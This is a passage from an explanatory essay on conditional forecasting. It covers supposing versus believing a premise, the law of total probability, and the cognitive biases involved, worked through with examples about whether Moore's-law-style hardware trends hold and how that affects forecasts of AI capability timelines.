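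Now suppose a government guarantees T by paying for cheaper chips regardless of demand. T is then no longer evidence about demand, which still has an even chance of being strong, so the probability of Y is 1/2 × 0.7 + 1/2 × 0.1, or 0.4. A forecaster who wants to know what 2035 will be like if the trend continues should use 0.5. But a minister deciding whether to fund the subsidy should use 0.4, because the subsidy won't bring the strong demand that usually comes with cheaper chips.

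### Acceptance and belief

Philosophers use the word "acceptance" for treating a claim as true for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* gives the example of a lawyer who accepts that her client is innocent while she argues the case, even though the evidence has convinced her that he is guilty. She can drop the assumption at brunch with friends. She chose to accept his innocence for professional reasons, but she couldn't have chosen to believe it, because beliefs mostly respond to evidence involuntarily.

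The philosopher Jonathan Cohen, who did much to establish the distinction between belief and acceptance, described accepting a claim as adopting a policy of using it as a premise. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), he asks whether a jury's verdict should express what the jurors involuntarily believe or what they voluntarily accept. P(T) expresses a forecaster's belief and should change only with evidence, but the forecaster can choose to suppose T simply because it is convenient.

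But acceptance usually guides action as well as thought. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992) argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one situation and not in another. He distinguishes acceptance from both belief and "mere supposition". A company that signs a contract that pays off only if T holds has accepted T in his sense, and it will lose money if T fails. Someone working out P(Y given T) has only supposed T, which is safe at any value of P(T), whereas the company needs P(T) to be high enough to justify the risk.

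Supposing a claim also brings stricter logical demands than believing it. Dellsén argues in *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance* that the premises someone treats as given in order to understand something must be consistent, and that the person must accept whatever follows from them. Dellsén thinks belief is too closely tied to confidence for this rule. Someone who is 94% sure of each of two independent claims should be only 88% sure that both are true, so they might reasonably believe each claim but hesitate to believe that both are true. A forecaster who supposes both claims has to accept them together. The 12% chance that at least one is false remains, and it grows with every further claim the forecaster takes for granted.

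### When ignoring a doubt is harmless

People ignore small doubts all the time, and usually with good results. Staffel, in *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?*, illustrates this with someone who wonders whether it will rain at a tennis match but can't remember where the match is. They give New York and Boston a probability of 0.48 each and Los Angeles 0.04. The chance of rain is 0.7 in New York, 0.9 in Boston and 0.1 in Los Angeles, so the full calculation gives:

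0.48 × 0.7 + 0.48 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.772

If they rule out Los Angeles, they can average the other two cities and get 0.8, which is easier and almost right.

The shortcut works because Los Angeles was so unlikely. If its probability were 0.4, and the other two cities had 0.3 each, the full calculation would give 0.52. Ignoring Los Angeles would still give 0.8, an error ten times as large as before. T is much closer to this second case, because its chance of failing is also about 0.4. A forecaster can therefore assume T to make the reasoning easier, but can't ignore the chance that T fails when giving the final answer, as the tennis fan ignored Los Angeles.

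Staffel also explains why the shortcut can go wrong even while someone is using it. After ruling out Los Angeles, a consistent person raises the probability of each of the other two cities from 0.48 to 0.5 so that the total is still 1. People probably don't adjust every belief that depends on the location, because it would take too much work. Staffel argues that the resulting inconsistencies are usually small, because people mostly ignore unlikely possibilities. A forecaster who supposes T is ignoring a possibility with a probability of 0.4, so the adjustments are larger. The forecaster should work out the important ones on paper, such as the weights on the growth rates.

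High stakes are another reason not to ignore even a small doubt. In Staffel's example, a traveller deciding whether to buy insurance shouldn't simply assume there will be no accident, because medical treatment could bankrupt them.

### What the method buys

The most obvious benefit is less work. Ten uncertain yes-or-no claims can combine in 1,024 ways, and supposing one of them true leaves 512. Staffel cites a 1990 proof by Gregory Cooper that calculating probabilities is "NP-hard" in general, which means that no known method stays fast for every problem as the number of connected claims grows. Supposing some of the claims true makes the calculation easier because fewer remain uncertain.

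The method also helps people find out what they disagree about. Suppose that Y can't happen without T. One forecaster gives T a probability of 0.9 and Y, given T, 0.3. Another gives T 0.45 and Y, given T, 0.6. Both put the probability of Y at 0.27, but the first is more confident that chips will get cheaper, and the second is more confident that cheap chips would lead to Y. Two people might instead give very different probabilities for Y but the same probability for Y given T. They then disagree only about T, so they can look at chip prices instead of arguing about software.

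A third benefit is that the forecaster can change their mind about T without revising the conditional forecast. If memory prices stay high until 2029 and the forecaster lowers P(T) from 0.6 to 0.4, the 0.49 for Y given T should change only if the news also affects Y in some way other than through T. A collapse in spending on AI, for example, would make T less likely but would also reduce the number of customers for the software, even in futures where T held. Staffel cites experiments by Zhao and Osherson in which people changed their conditional probabilities when they should have kept them the same.

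### Bostrom's dates for human-level hardware

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used Moore's law in this way to estimate when computers would match the processing power of a human brain. He started with two estimates of that power. The first, roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second, is the product of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons, 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The roboticist Hans Moravec reached the second, 10¹⁴, by scaling up from the computing needed to imitate the retina. The fastest computer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Assuming speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom estimated that computers would reach the lower figure in 2004–2008 and the higher one in 2015–2024.

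He wrote that Moore's law must fail sooner or later and probably had little predictive power beyond the next fifteen years, or about 2012. For later dates, he thought a forecaster would have to examine what was physically feasible and accept a wider range of dates. But his range for the higher figure lies entirely after 2012 and comes from the same two doubling times. It allows for uncertainty about the trend's speed, but not for the chance that the trend would end.

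He expresses the doubt again in his conclusion, where the dates apply "if Moore's law continues to hold". He then gives reasons to expect it to hold for another ten or fifteen years, adds that there was no direct reason to think it would stop after that, and concludes that the hardware would "likely" exist by 2025. Gott's formula, applied to a law that was 32 years old in 1997, gives a probability of 0.82 that it would last until 2004 but only 0.54 that it would last until 2024. The case for the earlier date was therefore much stronger than the case for the later one, but he uses the single word "likely" to cover all his doubt about the trend.

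In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) again warns that Moore's law could stop at any time, and again gives a date. He calculates that a doubling every two years would bring the higher figure before 2019. That date also depends on IBM's plans for Blue Gene, because Bostrom started from that computer, which IBM planned to finish around 2005 and expected to do 10¹⁵ operations per second. If he had started from the fastest computer of 2000, which did about 10¹³, the date would have been about 2027. The Blue Gene machine that held the record in October 2005 did 2.6 × 10¹⁴, as he reported in a postscript to the earlier paper.

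But his main claim in 2000 was only that human-level computing power would "almost certainly" arrive well before 2050. Speed had to double only every 3.8 years to rise from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ in fifty years. A forecaster who can't quantify the doubt can sometimes choose a claim that would still be true if progress slowed severely, as this one would have been.

In another postscript, from 2008, Bostrom explained that he had set out the case *for* superintelligence (an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field) by 2033, and that he gave it less than a 50% chance. The postscript doesn't separate his doubt about hardware from his doubt about software, so readers can't update his forecast now that they know how the hardware turned out.

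### Legg's forecast from 2009

Shane Legg made a bolder forecast about hardware the year before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind. His blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) plotted the speeds of the fastest computers over the previous 50 years. He noted that people had told him in 1990, and again in 2000, that such growth couldn't last another decade. He predicted that it would roughly continue, reaching about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030, "even if things slow down a bit". He concluded that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle to AGI, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms.

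The TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers twice a year by their speed on LINPACK, shows how accurate these forecasts were. Legg also measured speed on LINPACK, a standard test that uses 64-bit arithmetic.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Forecast date | Date the record passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 2004–2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁷ | 2015–2024 | 2018 |
| Bostrom, 2000 | 10¹⁷ | before 2019 | 2018 |
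| Legg, 2009 | 10¹⁸ | by 2020 | 2022 |
| Legg, 2009 | 10²⁰ | before 2030 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ in November 2025 |

Bostrom's dates were right, including the ones beyond his fifteen-year limit. Their accuracy doesn't make the limit a mistake, since an event with a probability of 0.54 happens slightly more often than not. But part of the growth came from bigger budgets, and in 2000 Bostrom recommended tracking the computing power that a fixed sum would buy.

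The date in Legg's first forecast was about two years too early. The record rose from 1.8 × 10¹⁵ in late 2009 to 4.4 × 10¹⁷ in late 2020, or about 65% a year. Reaching 10¹⁸ by then required 78% a year, roughly the pace of the previous twelve years. Growth continued but slowed, and whether the trend "roughly" held is open to argument. Japan's Fugaku, the fastest machine of 2020, passed 10¹⁸ that year on a different test that allows lower-precision numbers.

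The choice of number format matters even more for the second forecast. Legg's forecast will almost certainly fail on LINPACK, the measure he used. To reach 10²⁰ by the end of 2029, the record would have to grow by about 170% a year from late 2025, after growing only about fourfold in the previous five years. The forecast has already come true for calculations on 16-bit numbers, which matter more for AI. In theory, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do 10²⁰ of these per second, and xAI's Colossus already had more chips than that in 2025.

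The shortfall in 2020 did little to weaken Legg's argument, because a machine at 4.4 × 10¹⁷ was half as fast as predicted but still several times faster than Bostrom's higher estimate for the brain. Legg could have told readers that his conclusion would hold even if growth fell well short of his forecast.

Legg expressed his doubt about the trend mainly in his graph. He drew the 2019 point, which was based on IBM's discussions of a future machine, in grey because nine years was "a while away". He then turned to algorithms and expressed no further doubt about the trend. His most likely year for human-level AGI was 2025, his average was 2028, and his 90% range ran from 2018 to 2036. He said the average was later because of the probability he gave to the 2030s, but didn't say whether any of that probability reflected the chance that hardware would stall.

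Later statements don't settle this. Legg (2011) kept the same average and most likely year, specified a log-normal distribution (a skewed curve with a long tail of late dates), and added the condition that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". Such a curve starting at the end of 2011 reaches 90% in about 2036, but in an interview the same year Legg put the 90% point at 2050. The interviewer also asked him to assume no wars or disasters, so that condition can't explain the 14-year gap. The gap might reflect doubt about chips, doubt about algorithms, or just a rough answer to a quick question. Nobody can tell which without a separate probability for the hardware.

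According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg more recently gave even odds that by 2028 an artificial agent will be able to do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. His forecast has changed little since 2009, even though the record for supercomputer speed grew more slowly than he expected.

### How supposing a claim makes it seem likelier

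Bostrom and Legg both lost track of some doubt while reasoning, and psychologists have found that people tend to do this. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Derek Koehler reviewed experiments in which people explained why something might happen, or imagined that it had happened, before judging how likely it was. Doing so generally made them more confident that it would happen. Before the 1976 American presidential election, for example, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did, although neither group had learned anything new about the election.

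Koehler concluded that people become more confident in a claim after any task that makes them temporarily treat it as true. They organise the problem around the claim, interpret unclear evidence to fit it and stop looking for alternatives. A forecaster who spends a week supposing T does all of this for much longer than the people in a typical experiment. Nobody has measured the effect on a ten-year forecast of chip prices, but there is little reason to expect forecasters to avoid it.

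People make a related error when they reason in stages. Gettys, Kelly and Peterson (1973) found that when people had to judge an uncertain fact and then use it to judge something else, they tended to pick the most likely answer at the first stage and continue as if it were certain. Murphy and Ross (1994), in *Predictions from Uncertain Categorizations*, found the same habit with sets of drawings by different children. Participants learned one feature of a new drawing, decided which child had probably made it, and then predicted another feature. They based their predictions mostly on that child's drawings, even when they admitted that another child might well have made the new one.

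With T at 0.6, this habit would treat a moderately likely condition as certain. The error also grows with each stage of a forecast. If the most likely result at each of three stages has a probability of 0.6 given the earlier results, all three will happen only 22% of the time. Someone who assumes the most likely result at each stage ends up with a clear, detailed story that is probably wrong but contains no sign of that.

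People can also suppose a claim too weakly. Staffel mentions experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2012) in which people who supposed a claim changed their other judgements less than people who learned it was true, although both groups should have drawn the same conclusions. A forecaster could therefore make both mistakes at once, becoming too confident in T and also adjusting the probability of Y too little when supposing T. To check for the second mistake, they can imagine reading in January 2036 that performance per dollar did rise more than tenfold, and ask whether they would still give Y the same probability.

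### Fixing P(T) first

The best-supported remedy is to make people explain how they could be wrong. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and asked how sure they were of their choices. Writing down reasons against the chosen answer brought their confidence closer to their accuracy, but writing down reasons for it did not. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read studies on both sides of the question. Asking them to be fair and unbiased did little good. It worked much better to ask whether they would have judged each study the same way if its results had been the opposite.

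For T, this means writing an account of how performance per dollar rose less than tenfold. Memory might have stayed expensive, transistors might have stopped shrinking with nothing to replace them, or several ordinary bad years might have come in a row. This account has to be about as detailed as the one in which T came true, because detail also affects judgement. Staffel describes the "unpacking" effect, in which people give a lower probability to someone buying a car than the total they give to that person buying a Volkswagen, a Porsche and so on. A forecaster who lists ten ways for T to fail and describes success in a single phrase will probably overcorrect.

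Settling P(T) before supposing T is safer still. The forecaster writes down 0.6, the date and the main reasons, and then works out what follows if T holds. If T later feels more like 0.8, they can check whether they have found evidence that justifies the change, which would have to be about 2.7 times as likely if T holds as if it fails. If they have only been imagining a world with cheap chips, the figure should stay at 0.6. Two people could also divide the work, with one estimating P(T) and the other P(Y given T), so that the person who supposes T never has to judge how likely it is.

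Supposing T sometimes turns up evidence about T itself. While working through the consequences, the forecaster might notice for the first time how heavily T depends on the cost of memory. If that cost looks hard to cut, the forecaster has a good reason to lower P(T). The forecaster should then stop supposing T, revise the probability, write the reason beside it, and start again from the new figure.

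## Combining the conditional forecast with the probability of its condition

The forecaster now has a probability of about 0.6 for T and about 0.5 for Y if T holds. To calculate the overall probability of Y, they also need the probability of Y if T fails and a formula that combines the three.

### Adding the two branches

Y can happen either with T or without it, and never both, so its probability is a sum:

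P(Y) = P(Y and T) + P(Y and not T)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(Y and T) equals P(T) × P(Y given T). Rewriting the other term in the same way gives:

P(Y) = P(T) × P(Y given T) + P(not T) × P(Y given not T)

This is the law of total probability. It holds whether or not T causes Y.

To estimate P(Y given not T), the forecaster supposes that T fails and repeats the earlier steps. They should picture a world where chips still improve. At the long-run doubling time of 2.5 years, the random-walk formula without autocorrelation gives a median rise of about sixfold among outcomes below tenfold. The forecaster might then put the chance of the right software at 0.5 and the chance of enough customers at 0.3, which gives an estimate of 0.15. These numbers are also invented, and we can round the earlier 0.49 for P(Y given T) to 0.50.

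Someone who knew only the trend's age might use Gott's figure for P(T), which is 0.86 for a trend 60 years old and 0.67 for one 20 years old. Those are chances of lasting ten years without a break, so they only approximate T. With each of them, and with the 0.6 that also takes account of limits, costs and ordinary bad years, the formula gives:

- 0.86 × 0.50 + 0.14 × 0.15 = 0.45
- 0.67 × 0.50 + 0.33 × 0.15 = 0.38
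- 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.36

The last line is easier to follow as a count. In 100 possible futures, T holds in 60, and Y happens in 30 of those. T fails in the other 40, and Y happens in 6 of those, so Y happens in 36 of the 100. The result, 0.36, is an average of 0.50 and 0.15 weighted by the probability of each branch, so any figure outside that range is an arithmetic mistake.

### Leaving out a branch

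The most common mistake is to report 0.50, as if T were certain. This overstates the probability by only 0.05 if P(T) is 0.86, which few people would notice, but by 0.14 if P(T) is 0.6.

More careful forecasters sometimes make the opposite mistake. They remember that T is uncertain, multiply 0.86 by 0.50, and report 0.43. That is the probability that T and Y both happen, so it leaves out the cases where Y happens without T. As a forecast of Y, 0.43 is too low by 0.02. The error would be 0.06 if P(T) were 0.6 and 0.09 if it were 0.4. In the last case, the forecaster would report 0.20 instead of 0.29. Multiplying gives the right forecast of Y only if Y can't happen without T.

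A forecaster who has no idea how likely Y is without T can still put bounds on P(Y) by setting P(Y given not T) to 0 and then to 1. If P(T) is 0.6 and P(Y given T) is 0.50, the bounds are 0.30 and 0.70. If the forecaster is sure that cheap computing doesn't make Y less likely, P(Y given not T) can't exceed 0.50, so the upper bound falls to 0.50.

### How much P(T) matters

Rearranging the formula shows what an error in P(T) does to the forecast:

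P(Y) = P(Y given not T) + P(T) × [P(Y given T) − P(Y given not T)]

The bracketed term is the difference between the probabilities of Y with and without T, here 0.35, so every 10 points of error in P(T) changes P(Y) by 3.5 points. Lowering P(T) from 0.86 to 0.67 lowers P(Y) by about 7 points. Across the defensible range for P(T), from 0.4 to 0.75, P(Y) rises by 12 points, from 0.29 to 0.41.

Errors in the other two numbers can matter more. With P(T) at 0.6, an error of 10 points in P(Y given T) moves the forecast by 6 points, and the same error in P(Y given not T) moves it by 4. In this example, someone who has spent a month on chip prices and an afternoon on software and customers should probably have spent more of that time on software and customers.

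The width of the gap depends on what Y is:

| Kind of outcome | P(Y given T) | P(Y given not T) | P(Y) if P(T) = 0.4 | P(Y) if P(T) = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends mostly on software | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Running example | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Depends mostly on cheap chips | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.69 |

In the top row, two people who disagree sharply about Moore's law should still give nearly the same forecast, so they have little reason to settle that disagreement. In the bottom row, the forecast is nearly equal to P(T).

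The gap also depends on the threshold the forecaster chose for T. If T is a tenfold rise in performance per dollar but Y needs only a fivefold rise, Y will still happen in many of the futures where T fails, so T poorly separates the futures with Y from those without it. A condition is most useful when its threshold is near the level at which the probability of Y changes.

Even a modest gap can change what someone should do. Suppose a company will invest if P(Y) is above 0.40. It then needs P(T) to be above (0.40 − 0.15) / 0.35, or 0.71, so the priors for a 60-year-old trend and a 20-year-old trend lead to opposite decisions. If the company needs P(Y) to be above only 0.25, the threshold for P(T) falls to 0.29. Every value in the defensible range is above that, so the company should invest whichever of these priors it uses.

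### A break at any date

T is a yes-or-no condition with a fixed deadline, but many forecasts are about *when* something will happen. A break in 2027 would delay Y far more than a break in 2040, so the forecaster needs a separate branch for each date at which the trend might break, rather than just two branches.

Suppose that Y happens as soon as performance per dollar reaches 100 times its level at the end of 2025. Suppose also that, until the trend breaks, performance per dollar doubles every 2.46 years, as it did in Epoch AI's older series of GPUs. The hazard of a break is a constant 2% a year, and after a break performance per dollar doubles every 8 years, a little under a third of the old pace. The example ignores ordinary fluctuations for now.

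A factor of 100 is 6.64 doublings. If the trend never breaks, these take 6.64 × 2.46, or 16.3 years, which puts Y in spring 2042. If it breaks after *s* years, it has completed *s*/2.46 doublings by then, and each of the rest takes 8 years:

years until Y = *s* + 8 × (6.64 − *s*/2.46) = 53.2 − 2.25*s*

An immediate break in the trend delays Y until 53 years from now, and a break after ten years delays it until about 31 years from now. Each extra year the trend lasts brings Y forward by two and a quarter years.

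The probability that the trend lasts the full 16.3 years is exp(−0.02 × 16.3), or 0.72. Y therefore has a 72% chance of arriving at exactly 16.3 years and a 28% chance of arriving later. Because the chance of arriving at 16.3 years is more than half, the median is also 16.3 years, the same as if the trend could not break.

The mean takes in every delay. A break after *s* years delays Y by 2.25 × (16.3 − *s*) years, and averaging this over all break dates, with no delay for the 72 futures that escape, gives:

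2.25 × [16.3 − (1 − 0.72)/0.02] = 5.4 years

The mean is 21.8 years when calculated with more decimal places than the line shows. For the 95th percentile, we need the time by which the trend has broken in only 5% of futures. That is −ln(0.95)/0.02, or 2.6 years, and a break then puts Y at 47.4 years, in 2073.

| Hazard per year | Chance of no break before Y | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
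| 0 | 1.00 | 16.3 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 1% | 0.85 | 16.3 | 19.2 | 41.6 |
| 2% | 0.72 | 16.3 | 21.8 | 47.4 |
| 4% | 0.52 | 16.3 | 26.1 | 50.3 |
| 5% | 0.44 | 21.9 | 28.0 | 50.8 |

The median does not change until the hazard reaches 4.2%, above which more than half of the futures contain a break before Y, and then it changes quickly. The 95th percentile, by contrast, changes most as the hazard rises from zero to 1%. If a break stopped progress altogether, 28% of futures would never reach Y and the mean would be infinite, but the median would still be 16.3 years.

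How doubt about the trend affects the forecast depends on how far away the target is. If the trend has a 2% chance of breaking each year, the chance that it has broken passes one half after 35 years. An unbroken trend would multiply performance per dollar by about 17,000 in that time. For any target beyond that, doubt about the trend moves the median too.

In the simple version, the chance of a break leaves the median unchanged only because every unbroken future reaches Y at the same moment. Adding the random-walk model's fluctuations, with a volatility of 0.23, spreads those arrivals over several years. The chance of a break then delays the median by a little over a year, still far less than the three decades it adds to the 95th percentile in the simple version. Readers given only a median of 2042 can tell almost nothing about whether the forecaster expects the trend to last.

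### The Uncertain Future

In practice several inputs are uncertain at once. An early tool for combining them was *Uncertain Future*, a web application that people used to estimate when AI would reach human level. Researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) built it mainly in the summer of 2008 and announced it in December 2009.

In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) explain that they built their forecasting tool because well-known futurists tended to tell one detailed story, which invites overconfidence. Users of the tool entered a separate probability distribution for each of several questions, including how long Moore's law would continue, how much computing it would take to model a brain, and how likely a nuclear war or other major disruption was. Someone with a favourite answer therefore still had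 to state how likely the other answers were. The tool listed experts' views beside each question, so a user who knew nothing about nuclear risk could use an expert's estimate.

*Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, the Uncertain Future's front page, describes the order of the questions. Users first considered whether human-level AI was possible at all. They then estimated how long it would take under "business as usual", meaning no catastrophe and no enhancement of human brains that seriously sped up research. Finally, they considered what would happen if either of those occurred. This is the same procedure as assuming T and accounting for its failure afterwards, with business as usual as the condition.

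*A5 Math*, one of the tool's technical notes, shows how the tool combined a user's answers about AI that copies the brain. For each year, the tool multiplied the probabilities that AI is possible in principle, that the best-funded project has enough hardware, and that neuroscience has advanced far enough. If a user's answers implied 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 for 2030, the result would be 0.22. This result covers only one route to human-level AI.

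The hardware probability was itself a combination. A project had enough hardware if

computing per dollar × dollars available > computing needed

and all three quantities were uncertain. Users gave a year for the end of Moore's law, but growth in the model didn't stop dead in that year. Computing per dollar approached a ceiling gradually. Because growth until then was exponential, uncertainty about the year became a large uncertainty about the height of the ceiling.

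To find the chance that business as usual had ended by a given year, the tool added the probability of a disaster to the probability of AI and subtracted their product, as *A10 Math* explains. Without the subtraction, the sum would count futures that contain both events twice. For example, probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3 would give 0.44.

Rayhawk and colleagues report that for many users the "mainline" scenario "turns out to have only a minority of their total probability". They give no figures for this, and they presented the paper in July 2009, five months before the public announcement, so it is better read as an observation about early users than as a survey result. But the arithmetic supports it. In the running example, with P(T) at 0.6, there are four possible stories:

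| Story | Probability |
|---|---|
| Computing gets ten times cheaper and Y follows | 0.30 |
| Computing gets ten times cheaper but Y doesn't happen | 0.30 |
| T fails and Y happens anyway | 0.06 |
| T fails and Y doesn't happen | 0.34 |

The scenario that a forecaster has spent weeks working out, in which T holds and leads to Y, has a probability of 0.30. T is more likely than not, and Y has an even chance if T holds, but this scenario still isn't the most likely of the four.

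The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends comparing the combined result with a direct guess at the overall probability. If the two differ widely, at least one is wrong. A direct guess of 0.6 for Y, for example, exceeds even P(Y given T), so no value of P(T) can produce it. The forecaster may have combined the separate estimates badly in their head, or the guess may reflect information that those estimates left out.

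The same page advises users to be cautious when choosing actions, without adjusting their probabilities to be safe. For example, a government that would suffer most if Y came early should keep its best estimate of P(T) rather than raise it, and give more weight to futures in which Y comes early when it decides what to prepare for.

The tool's main simplification was to treat a user's answers as independent. Its makers admitted that this makes very early and very late outcomes look too unlikely.

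Later models of this kind have produced the same long tail as the break-date example. In 2023 Epoch AI published a simulation of when AI might have an effect comparable to the industrial revolution. It drew random values for growth in spending, hardware and algorithms, and compared the resulting computing power with a random estimate of how much such an AI would need. Spending and algorithmic progress levelled off towards ceilings that were also random. The 10th percentile was 2025, the median 2029 and the 90th percentile 2084, so the gap after the median was about 14 times the gap before it. In some runs, growth slowed before computing power reached the requirement, which was then met decades later or never. Epoch AI said at the time that the output was not its overall view, and that models which only extrapolate can exaggerate the chance of a very long wait.

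A more recent example is *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will be able to do all of an AI developer's coding. One of its developers adjusted the model's output by hand to allow for things it might have missed, such as mistakes in its design and shortages of training data. The adjustment moved his median about a year and a half later, from late 2030 to mid-2032, and his 90th percentile 23 years later, from 2062 to 2085.

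### Delays from slower growth in computing

To fill in the two branches for a real capability, a forecaster needs to know how much later it would arrive if computing grew more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates this delay for AI agents. It measures capability by "time horizon", a metric from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An agent's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the agent can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. From 2019 to 2025, time horizon doubled about every seven months. The computing power that OpenAI used for research and development also grew at a steady rate over roughly the same years.

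Their model connects the two trends. An agent's time horizon depends on how much computing went into training it, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also use computing. In the model, growth in efficiency soon settles at a fixed multiple of growth in experimental computing. If training and experiments each keep the same share of the total, and the horizon rises as a fixed power of training computing, the result is simple:

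future horizon growth = future computing growth × (past horizon growth / past computing growth)

If computing grows half as fast (on a logarithmic scale), so does the horizon.

They tested this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share nearly the same algorithms but took different amounts of computing to train, so the theory predicts a straight line when horizon is plotted against computing on logarithmic scales. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation within each group, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model's training used its computing. But the points flattened slightly at the top, and two families are a small sample. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive.

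The forecast of future computing uses OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, as the news site The Information reported them, and assumes that growth then stays at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, computing grows at about the old pace until 2028 and then slows. Agents would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 if the trend continued. The delay would be seven years for a one-month horizon at 80% reliability, but only two years for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability.

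Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown, which is also why an early break had a larger effect than a late one. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 would be one year late, and one due at the start of 2032 would be four years late. The delays are longer if the forecast allows for the flattening in the data, because each further gain then takes more computing. The delay for the one-week horizon, for example, rises from two years to seven.

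The slowdown in this study comes from slower growth in spending. Whitfill and colleagues assume that calculations per dollar keep improving at their 2018–2025 rate, so their delays apply to a world in which something like T holds. If T also failed, the delays would be longer. The failure would matter more than it would now, because better hardware would supply a larger share of the growth in computing. If spending triples each year and performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, hardware supplies about a fifth of that growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. If spending grows by only 30% a year, hardware supplies about half.

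The model's assumption that only computing limits research on algorithms can be challenged, because it rules out the possibility that AI systems could rapidly improve AI software without more hardware. If that happened, the delays would shrink or disappear. Including human researchers makes little difference, since halving the growth in computing would then slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The dates also start from a doubling time of seven months. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* puts the more recent doubling time at about four months, and if that pace lasts, the milestones would arrive earlier with or without a slowdown.

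Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) gives a reason to expect spending to slow. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but building a data centre takes one to two years and building a leading chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Investors want to see what one round earns before they pay for the next, so longer projects also lengthen the wait between rounds. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing, growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until around 2035. The increase is less than a hundredfold, so adding a year for each tenfold increase would explain only about two of the five years of delay. The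 other three or so depend on how delays accumulate from round to round, which is the hardest part to check.

Other estimates of the effect range from small to very large. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that the computing used for training will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so growth equivalent to that of the past six years would take 20 to 25 years. When the AI Futures developers revised their model to assume slower growth in computing and research staff, the forecast date for an AI that outperforms the best human coders moved by only about a year. The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. The AI Futures date was around 2031, too soon for slower growth to have much effect, whereas the longer estimate covers the decades after the slowdown begins.

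How much the chance of a slowdown matters depends on the forecaster's question. Suppose the forecaster takes at face value Whitfill and colleagues' dates for agents reaching a one-month horizon at 50% reliability, which are 2029 without a slowdown and 2033 with one. If the question is whether agents will reach that horizon by the end of 2031, the probability of yes is the probability that there is no slowdown. If the deadline is the end of 2035, the answer is yes in both cases, and the forecaster doesn't need that probability.

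## When the trend and the other premises depend on each other

An outcome that needs a lot of computing depends on how fast chips improve and how much people spend on them. Let **S** be the premise that yearly spending on computing keeps growing until 2035. If outcome Y needs both the trend T and S, the forecaster has to estimate the probability that both hold. Multiplying their separate probabilities usually gives the wrong answer.

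### Joint probabilities

Suppose a forecaster is more confident about chips than the earlier estimate of 0.6, and gives T a probability of 0.8 and S a probability of 0.6. Multiplying these gives a 0.48 probability that both hold, but this is correct only if T and S are independent, meaning that learning whether T holds would not change the probability of S. Otherwise, the forecaster has to multiply P(T) by P(S given T), as in the earlier formula for T and Y. If they think people will spend more freely on chips that keep improving, they might put P(S given T) at 0.7. The probability that both hold is then 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56.

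Choosing 0.7 for P(S given T) also fixes the probability of S if T fails. Since 0.6 = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × P(S given not T), P(S given not T) must be 0.2, and the forecaster should check whether they believe that figure too. T fails in only a fifth of futures, so raising the probability of S from 0.6 to 0.7 when T holds requires lowering it from 0.6 to 0.2 when T fails. Someone who thinks spending would still have a 0.4 chance of growing if chips disappointed must either lower P(S given T) to 0.65 or raise P(S) to 0.64.

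| | T and S independent | P(S given T) = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Only T holds | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Only S holds | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Both fail | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The dependence makes it a sixth more likely that both premises hold, but twice as likely that both fail. A forecaster who wrongly assumes independence will therefore greatly underestimate the chance of the worst case for Y.

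The forecaster can also multiply P(S) by P(T given S). The joint probability must be the same, so P(T given S) must be 0.56 / 0.6, or about 0.93. If the forecaster guesses 0.8 instead, the two orders give 0.56 and 0.48, so at least one of the guesses is wrong.

With more premises, each new probability has to suppose all the earlier ones:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

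### Why premises rise and fall together

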